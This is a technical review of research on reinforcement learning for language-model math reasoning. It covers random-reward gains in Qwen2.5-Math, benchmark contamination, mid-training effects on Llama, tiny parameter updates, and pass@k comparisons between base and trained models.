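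Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the cause. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and random rewards often raised the MATH-500 score even without it. They also calculate that the rest of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the training runs, because the larger part averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small effect can still add up if it always points the same way.

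The effect of random rewards also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that scores stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but could rise or fall considerably under GRPO and the related PPO.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards mislead them less. If n of G attempts are correct, they calculate the expected loss compared with correct rewards as

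n(G − n)/G

For 16 attempts, n(G − n)/G is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is also the whole benefit that correct rewards would have brought, so random rewards bring no benefit on average in either case. The formula can explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

In their experiments, random rewards without clipping raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. So the effect is not unique to Qwen. Leaked questions could still explain it, though, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the model's Llama base and its teacher, R1. *Mirage or Method?* links such effects to whether the base model can already solve the task within several attempts, which would also fit a model distilled from R1.

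### The habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues identified writing Python code as one habit that training could strengthen. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it also predicted the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

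If both success rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%

That is a gain of 10 points, about half of the reported 21.4. The switch to code could have contributed less, because the model may have used code mainly on problems suited to code. In the team's breakdown, which averages over several rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

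To test whether code causes the improvement, the researchers made the untrained model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python. Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same statement lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. But two prompts that do not mention Python raised Qwen's score by similar amounts. One from another research team gave 63.2%, and the meaningless placeholder text gave 68.8%. So the Python statement may have helped partly because the default prompt was poor.

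When training rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as expected if its earlier gain came from code. But the incorrect reward still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before, though it raised AMC and AIME scores less than before. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the model. Shao and colleagues therefore present code as one example of a habit that training can amplify, not as the full explanation.

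By contrast, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers but was more accurate without it, at 61.5% against 39.9%. It improved clearly with the four rewards other than the random one, and nearly all its improvement came from switching from code to words. The lack of a clear gain from random rewards fits the clipping explanation, in which they strengthen a model's usual habit whether or not that habit improves accuracy.

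### Completing questions from their first 60%

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gain to leaked test questions instead. The researchers gave models only the beginning of a question and had them continue it. In one example, they gave the models "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the start of a MATH-500 question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question about divisors.

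The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly after seeing its first 60%, in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

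Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before the last two tests existed. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the shortened questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained many of the older questions, probably with solutions.

This is strong evidence of a leak, but only indirect evidence about what random rewards do. A model that had memorized the answers should have scored well before training. The prompt partly explains why Qwen2.5-Math-7B didn't. Without a chat template, the model answered more MATH-500 questions when given only 60% of their text than it did when Shao and colleagues tested it on complete questions with Qwen's default prompt. Training could therefore have raised the score by undoing the damage from the prompt, whether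 the model then recalled the answers or worked them out.

The leak is also compatible with the clipping explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that memorized solutions consist of tokens with very high probability, which clipping favors. On new problems, a typical token might have a probability of only 50%. Clipping then keeps it between 40% and 60%, and random rewards have few high-probability tokens to amplify.

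### Correct, random and inverted rewards on new arithmetic

To remove the leak, the researchers built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems generated by a program. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins these at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, in 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems for each number of steps. One of the five-step problems is

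45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The inner bracket is 5 − 42,875 = −42,870. Dividing 94/6 by it gives about −0.000365, so the whole expression equals 2,025 + 0.000365 + 6,561, or 8,586.000365.

Models rarely get every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give them almost nothing to learn from. The researchers gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, the reward is

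1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. In the example, 8,586 earns almost 1 and 8,587 about 0.5. An answer of 9,000 still earns 0.48, because it is off by only 5%.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps and, separately, on 700 with ten, and tested it on 300 others of each length.

| Reward | Effect on new problems |
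|---|---|
| Correct | Steady improvement |
| Random | Unstable; at most small gains with five steps, which faded with ten |
| Inverted, so that better answers earn less | Rapid collapse |

With correct rewards, the trained model's average reward exceeded the untrained model's best in 16 attempts per problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved, but its average did not exceed its own best of 16 before training.

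The researchers conclude that the random-reward gain on MATH-500 came from leaked questions and not from Qwen's strength in mathematics. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the absence of leaked questions is not the only way RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500. Long decimal arithmetic leaves little choice of method, so a model gains less from using a method that already works well for it. The training set was also small. The results show that random rewards do not improve Qwen on every kind of problem, but they don't establish why.

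A later experiment found gains from random rewards on problems that could not have leaked. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its development on newly generated school word problems. The version from the end of general pretraining started at 2.5%. Correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards added 4.3. A version from early in mid-training started at 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

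Most of that average gain of 26.8 points came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the finished OLMo 2. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, so its score doesn't measure what random rewards achieve by themselves.

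In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model had no problems to practice on and no information about right answers, so it must have become better at using skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may just have found a more reliable way of writing its answers. Random rewards can therefore work without a leak, though a leak may still explain much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500.

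### Layers 18 to 20

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recalled answers inside a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. During training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret this difference in Qwen as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

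Yan and colleagues then copied the trained model's internal signals into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see where this restored the correct answers. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's information separately and seems to store much of what a model knows. Copying the MLP signals restored correct answers much better than copying the attention signals. Accuracy stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to it.

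In a more direct test, they put the untrained model's MLP weights back into some layers of the trained model. The table shows the percent accuracy on questions the model got wrong before training and right afterward.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78 | 50 |
| Trained | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92 | 78 |
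| Untrained, except for layers 21–22 | 80 | 32 |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500. Accuracy on questions the model had solved all along hardly changed, and accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% in every version. The researchers also strengthened or weakened ten neurons in one layer at a time. In layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated tests by 4.4 points or lowered it by 3.8.

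These interventions are good evidence that much of the gain depends on the middle layers. They are weaker evidence that the gain comes from memorized answers, because Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. That would include questions the model got right because it wrote code more often after training. The untrained model also scored 78% on the MATH-500 group, even though those questions were chosen because it had failed them, which suggests that it could solve many of them before training.

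Results on Minerva Math also count against the memorization account. Yan and colleagues treat this benchmark as contaminated because the model's score on it rose so much, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 questions in the truncated-question test. Yet restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on it by 16 points, more than on MATH-500. These layers may therefore matter for newly solved questions in general, whether or not the questions leaked.

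Yan and colleagues also built a detector that weakens the suspect neurons only when a question looks leaked. It acted on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions. The model then failed 19 of the 128, so most of the flagged questions stayed solved. The detector never acted on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the unchanged scores there don't show that the neurons are unimportant for new problems.

The study does not settle the disagreement, because recalling an answer and switching to a familiar method could both depend on the same layers. To separate them, researchers could restore these layers and test the model on MATH-500 questions with new numbers, where a remembered answer would be wrong but a remembered method would still work.

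### Papers that tested only Qwen2.5

Whichever explanation is right, a rise of 15 or 20 points on MATH-500 does not show that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned anything from a new reward. Shao and colleagues re-tested two published methods, one that rewards the majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on other families. This undermines any claim that the methods work for language models in general, though it doesn't make them useless.

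A random-reward run with the same prompt, data and number of steps would be a better control than the untrained model alone, because it would account for improvements that come from the training procedure regardless of the reward. It needs several seeds, since one unusual run could make the new method look much worse or better than it is. Correct rewards raised scores by 7.7 points more than random ones on MATH-500 and 5.1 points more on AIME 2024. These differences don't measure new skill, since correct rewards may simply bring out existing ability more thoroughly.

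The success of random rewards also doesn't show that correct rewards work in the same way. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code more often at first, then less often as it got better at solving problems in words. It also kept improving when only correct answers without Python earned a reward. The Decoder's headline, *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data*, is therefore too strong. On RandomCalculation, where memorized answers could not help, correct rewards raised the model's score above its previous best of 16 attempts. Part of that gain may come from closer approximations, since the reward gave partial credit, but random rewards produced no comparable gain.

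## The same training applied to Qwen, Llama and other base models

Even with correct rewards, reinforcement learning helps some base models far more than others. Two models of the same size can start from similar scores, go through identical training and finish 30 points apart. In most explanations, the gap comes from what the models learned before fine-tuning.

### Qwen and Llama on the same number game

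Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, so differences in what the models know should matter less than in a contest. The researchers trained the models for 250 steps with PPO, which is related to GRPO, using four attempts per problem.

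Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy rose. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four behaviors in the answers. The examples here are invented for the problem above.

| Behavior | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification | "30 + 4 is 34, which is too high" |
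| Backtracking | "Adding doesn't work, so I'll try multiplying" |
| Subgoal setting | "First I'll make 8, then I'll multiply it by 4" |
| Backward chaining | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8" |

Before training, all four behaviors were much more common in Qwen's answers than in Llama's, and more common than even in Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more frequent. Llama rarely used any of the four behaviors throughout training.

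These behaviors can raise a Countdown score without any improvement in arithmetic. Suppose each combination a model tries has a 5% chance of reaching the target. The chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A model that checks each result and moves on after a failure can make all 20 tries within one answer. Its pass@1 then rises from 5% to 64%, which would have been its pass@20 with one try per answer.

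### Solutions with wrong answers

Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the counts alone do not show that the behaviors caused the gain. To test whether they did, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama briefly on Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions and included whichever behaviors the researchers asked for. After priming with all four behaviors, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning.

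Longer answers alone did not have this effect. When the researchers primed Llama with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real solutions, it still finished at about 30% to 35%.

They also primed Llama with solutions that showed all four behaviors but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, this version did as well as the one primed with correct solutions, so Llama's gain did not depend on seeing correct answers during priming. More likely, priming taught it to search, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the searches that reached the target. In the version primed with all four behaviors, verification and backtracking became more common during reinforcement learning, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined.

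This is consistent with reinforcement learning drawing out abilities the model already had, but the priming may have taught Llama something new. A much stronger model wrote the priming solutions, and even those with wrong answers can still contain correct arithmetic and show how to work through the combinations. Every set of solutions with real reasoning also included backtracking, so the experiment did not test whether verification or subgoal setting would have been enough without it.

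Another experiment used ordinary mathematical text instead of solved games. The researchers selected one group of web documents that showed the four behaviors and another that showed almost none. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama trained on the first set matched Qwen, while Llama trained on the second improved little. Because the same model rewrote both sets in the same format, neither Qwen's writing style nor the format explains the difference.

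Countdown suits these behaviors unusually well because the problem states the number that the answer must reach. AIME problems give no such target, so a model can check its steps but often cannot tell whether its final answer is right. These behaviors explain why one base model learned Countdown faster in the experiment, but they may explain less of a gain on contest problems.

### Mid-training that made Llama respond

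In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same two base models using GRPO on about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 attempts per problem. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose. Llama often wrote an answer box immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Its scores barely improved, and its GSM8K score fell.

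The researchers then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different data before the same reinforcement learning:

| Mid-training data | Effect on Llama after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus, mathematical web pages | Small gain; the model still repeated itself |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, mathematical web pages refined by a language model | Large gain |
| The same, with 10% questions and short solutions | No further gain |
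| The same, with 10% questions and long solutions | Further gain, but unstable training |
| Short solutions and 1% general instructions | Better than short solutions alone, after 200 steps |

The long solutions included second thoughts and changes of approach, which fits the Countdown results. But the web pages also made a large difference before the researchers added any solutions, so these behaviors are probably not the whole explanation.

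To make its final models, the team trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, nearly three-quarters of them from its own larger collection of refined mathematical web pages. It then trained on another 20 billion tokens, of which 30% were questions and solutions and 10% were instructions. The total of 220 billion tokens is more than twice the 100 billion in Olmo 3's mid-training. The table shows approximate MATH-500 scores, in percent, for the version trained on long solutions.

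| 3B model | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with mid-training | 26 | 65 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 66 | 28 |

Mid-training closed almost all of the gap with Qwen. The researchers also had to change the prompt and raise the length limit in stages, because models trained on long solutions became unstable during reinforcement learning. The data alone therefore doesn't explain why the final recipe worked.

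The result does not show that Llama acquired broad mathematical skill. In smaller trials, questions and solutions derived from datasets such as GSM8K and MATH helped more than those from general web pages, and the team chose its final data because it resembled competition tests. Much of the long-solution data also came from DeepSeek's R1, so distillation and practice on similar problems could both have contributed to the 65%.

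### Training only 13 numbers

If most of a gain comes from ability the base model already had, a very small change to the model might be enough to bring it out. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small the change could be. They started from LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Even the smallest LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8B model. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

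W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions in the original matrix. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many of the model's matrices can share. The update can therefore only strengthen, weaken or mix signals that already pass strongly through the model.

Training just 13 parameters with GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, these parameters take up 26 bytes. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so the update can store only 0.03 bits per problem, too little to hold their answers, let alone a collection of new methods. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

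The update's small size is much stronger evidence against memorized answers than against a new skill. The 13 numbers change matrices throughout the network, so they can have a large effect, and they might combine existing skills in a way the base model never did.

The type of training also matters, since SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues explain that SFT makes a model fit every token of a written solution, including details irrelevant to the answer, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K training used four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the 13 numbers can store. Ordinary reinforcement learning could therefore teach a model much more than a tiny update can hold, so the success of a tiny update doesn't show that larger updates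 only bring out abilities the model already had.

### Does the tiny gain survive a better baseline?

The size of the gain is uncertain because the starting score is uncertain. Morris and colleagues compare the 91% with a baseline of 76%, but elsewhere they list 88.2% for the same untrained model, which would reduce the gain from 15 points to 3. On MATH-500, they report a rise from 64.6% to 74.6% after training 13 parameters. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1% for the untrained model, so the reported gain may mostly reflect a starting score that was too low.

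Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) provide a better test, because they used the same program to score every model before and after training. They trained ten models from four families, with 1.5B to 8B parameters. On the instruction-tuned Qwen models, training up to four numbers with GRPO changed GSM8K and MATH-500 scores by at most 1.2 points. This supports the suspicion about the baseline.

Base models give clearer evidence. The table shows GSM8K scores before training, in percent, and the change in percentage points after GRPO with four trained numbers. "Sampled" means the average of four attempts at temperature 1, and "greedy" means the model always picks the most likely token. The last column shows how often, early in training, all four attempts at a problem earned the same reward. GRPO can't learn from those attempts.

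| Model | Sampled | Change | Greedy | Change | Groups with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.9 | +6.9 | 88.0 | −1.3 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.4 | +11.2 | 68.8 | +7.9 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 18.2 | −1.8 | 28.7 | +1.7 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 | +1.4 | 43.9 | +1.4 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5 | −0.6 | 22.4 | +0.2 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 97% |

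On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B improved when sampled but not under greedy decoding. Even with 64 trained parameters, its sampled score reached only 80.7%, below the 88.0% that the untrained model scored with greedy decoding. The update seems mainly to have made the model less random, much as a lower temperature would. This is good evidence for elicitation, since the untrained model could already solve most of the problems.

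Qwen2.5-Math-7B's greedy score also rose, so less randomness cannot explain all of its gain. But Kulkarni and colleagues tested the model with a chat template, and using one lowered its MATH-500 score considerably in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. The four numbers may have partly undone this effect. A test with a better prompt would show how much of the greedy gain remains.

DeepSeek-Math-7B also trained heavily on mathematics before fine-tuning, yet an update of only four numbers barely changed its performance. Heavy mathematical pretraining is therefore not enough to make a model respond to a tiny update. A weak response also doesn't mean that the model lacks the ability or cannot acquire it, since DeepSeek's own SFT took its 7B math model to 82.9% on GSM8K.

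### Training problems that were too hard

The non-Qwen models may have responded weakly for a simpler reason. Kulkarni and colleagues trained all the 7B and 8B models on problems from the three hardest levels of MATH. Early in training, Qwen2.5-7B got 42% of its attempts at these problems right, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-Math-7B and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same recipe therefore gave Qwen many more useful comparisons between right and wrong attempts.

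LlMBO, the team's alternative to GRPO, partly tests this explanation because it doesn't need both right and wrong attempts at the same problem. It tries different values for the few trained numbers, measures the share of 256 problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model to choose the next values. With four trained numbers, it raised sampled MATH-500 scores by 10.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 12.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but changed the scores of the other four models in the table by less than half a point. GRPO's missing comparisons are therefore probably not the only problem.

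LlMBO also has trouble when a model solves very few problems. At a success rate of 3%, the model solves about eight of the 256 problems, give or take three by chance, so a small improvement is hard to detect. Small updates did improve Llama on easier training problems. Morris and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on GSM8K and reached 85% by training about 500 numbers, although training fewer than five had almost no effect. They estimate that Llama models need about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

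Larger updates helped Llama even on the hard problems. A LoRA with tens of millions of trained parameters raised Llama-3.1-8B's greedy score by 18.9 points on GSM8K, to 62.8%, and by 5.5 points on MATH-500, to 21.9%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same base model scored 55.1% and 20.8% with a few solved examples in the prompt and no further training. The two teams used different scoring programs, but the comparison suggests that solved examples could produce much of the GSM8K gain and most of the MATH-500 gain. The update may have to be large because the base model is far from answering in the required way, not because the update has to hold new skill.

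### How much credit belongs to fine-tuning

The OctoThinker scores show why a gain cannot always be divided between earlier training and fine-tuning. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning alone added about 3 points to Llama-3.2-3B, and mid-training alone added about 18. Together they added about 58, so about 37 of those points required both. A developer who started from the mid-trained model would correctly measure a gain of 39 points from reinforcement learning, but that figure would be a poor prediction for the original Llama.

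The base model's score doesn't fully show how much its earlier training contributes. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues saved Llama after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The two versions scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one with more mid-training scored higher afterward. Two base models with equal scores can therefore respond differently to the same method, and anyone comparing them can mistake the effect of earlier training for the effect of the method.

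The best control is to change only the earlier training, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their two sets of documents. This can show that a particular kind of data caused a better response, whereas comparing Qwen with Llama cannot, because their developers made many different choices at once.

To show that a fine-tuning method works in general, researchers need to test it on several base model families. Three versions of Qwen2.5 do not count as three families because they share much of their earlier training. Averages across families can also mislead when one model accounts for most of the gain. With four trained numbers, LlMBO beat GRPO by an average of 1.0 point on sampled MATH-500 answers across four general-purpose base models, but its lead was 3.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.1 to 0.4 on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek.

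Counting how often scores improve has a similar weakness. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models on GSM8K and report improvements in 58 of 72 comparisons on other math tests. Some of these improvements were only a tenth of a point. With 16 attempts per problem, the gains in points were:

| Model | GSM-Plus | MATH-500 | AIME 2026 |
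|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct | 11.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 5.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The Qwen-based model gained the least on GSM-Plus, the altered version of GSM8K, but the most on the harder tests, so which base model gains most depends on the test. The three models also differ in size and earlier fine-tuning, so the table does not isolate the effect of the base family.

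Several model families may have trained on the same public test questions, so a method could raise scores in all of them partly by making leaked answers easier to recall. Comparing families cannot rule this out, but researchers can search for leaks directly in open pretraining data such as Olmo 3's. A claim about a new method is most credible if the gain appears in an open model whose data has passed such a search, appears again in other families, and exceeds what random rewards or a better prompt can achieve on each model.

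## What reinforcement learning changed in Qwen3-4B

Researchers can test how much of a gain comes from ability a model already had by comparing the base model with its trained version, which is a more direct test than comparing model families. They can give the base model many attempts at each problem, or change small parts of its output to see which differences from the trained model account for the higher score.

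### Pass@k and its estimator

Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once, because each problem then counts only as solved or unsolved. Researchers usually run a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. For each problem, they then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include a correct one, and they average this share over the test:

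pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct (c = 2, n = 10) and k is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain no correct attempt, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 67%, and it underestimates pass@k on average.

A model that scores higher than another with one attempt per problem can score lower with many. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. B leads 60% to 5% on one attempt. With 64 attempts, A solves an expected 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, of the problems at least once, while B still solves 60%.

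### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models with versions that another team had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, using six tests that ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

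The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH set and tested it on 821 other problems from that set and on MATH-500. Scores are in percent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
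| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The 40-point gain on MATH-500 is probably overstated, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same base model. A poor prompt matters less at 256 attempts, because the base model has many chances to produce a readable answer. On Omni-MATH, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points over the whole run, more than chance would easily produce with 821 problems. But after 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, as were models trained with five other algorithms. These results support the claim that reinforcement learning makes few new problems solvable more strongly than the claim that it always makes some unsolvable.

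Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's ability remains limited by the base model's. In contrast, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. It may have learned methods from its teacher that the base model lacked.

### Lucky guesses on whole-number answers

Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would find the answer to 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each, and 64% with 1,024. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely can therefore have a higher pass@k by chance, without solving more problems.

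To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for five of six, and a seventh was unclear. Lucky guesses don't explain every success, though six problems are a very small sample.

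These solutions are also harder to judge than they seem. In one that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. Its method was valid, but either mistake alone would have led to a wrong answer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, and training did not improve results on Minerva Math.

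An 8B model judged each solution's reasoning several times. It had to reject incomplete solutions as well as wrong ones, so it may have favored the trained model for writing out more steps. The models it compared are also far too large to count as small. Still, the result shows that the base model's lead at large k can depend on whether flawed solutions count as correct.

### Longer training

Another reply is that most reinforcement learning runs are too short to produce new skills. The best-known long run is Nvidia's ProRL, which produced Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. According to Tu and colleagues, its developers report that the trained model finds solutions that repeated sampling from the starting model does not, especially on tasks where the starting model did badly.

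*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Qwen3-4B with up to 8,192 attempts per math problem. The later version solved 9 math problems that the starting model never solved, but it never solved 62 that the starting model did. In other subjects, it gained 39 problems and lost 113. Even identical models can solve different very hard problems by luck, but luck would produce about as many gains as losses.

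Part of the drop may come from fewer lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% at 8,192 attempts and the earlier trained version reached 83.3%, but random guessing would reach nearly 100% with that many attempts. Wu and colleagues also found that some trained models gave less varied final answers, which made them less likely to hit the right number by accident.

On three kinds of puzzles, the earlier trained version solved more problems than the starting model at every number of attempts tested, so longer training can expand what a model solves in practice. On a hard graph-coloring task, the trained version solved 96% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

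### Tasks that require new combinations

Ordinary math tests may be a poor way to detect new skills, because the base model can already solve many of the problems some of the time. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, instead built a task from functions that change a string of letters. In an invented example, f reverses a word and g doubles each letter, so applying f and then g to "cat" gives "ttaacc".

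The model first learned the individual functions. Reinforcement learning on combinations of them then taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including longer ones, while training it to predict the next token on the same data did not. In a post about the same experiments, the researchers report that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They argue that the pattern Yue and colleagues found holds only where the base model already does well.

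*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result in a small artificial system of symbol-rewriting rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. The researchers knew everything in the pretraining data, so test problems hidden in that data cannot explain the result. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found that models trained on the Countdown number game could solve larger games and use arrangements of operations absent from training.

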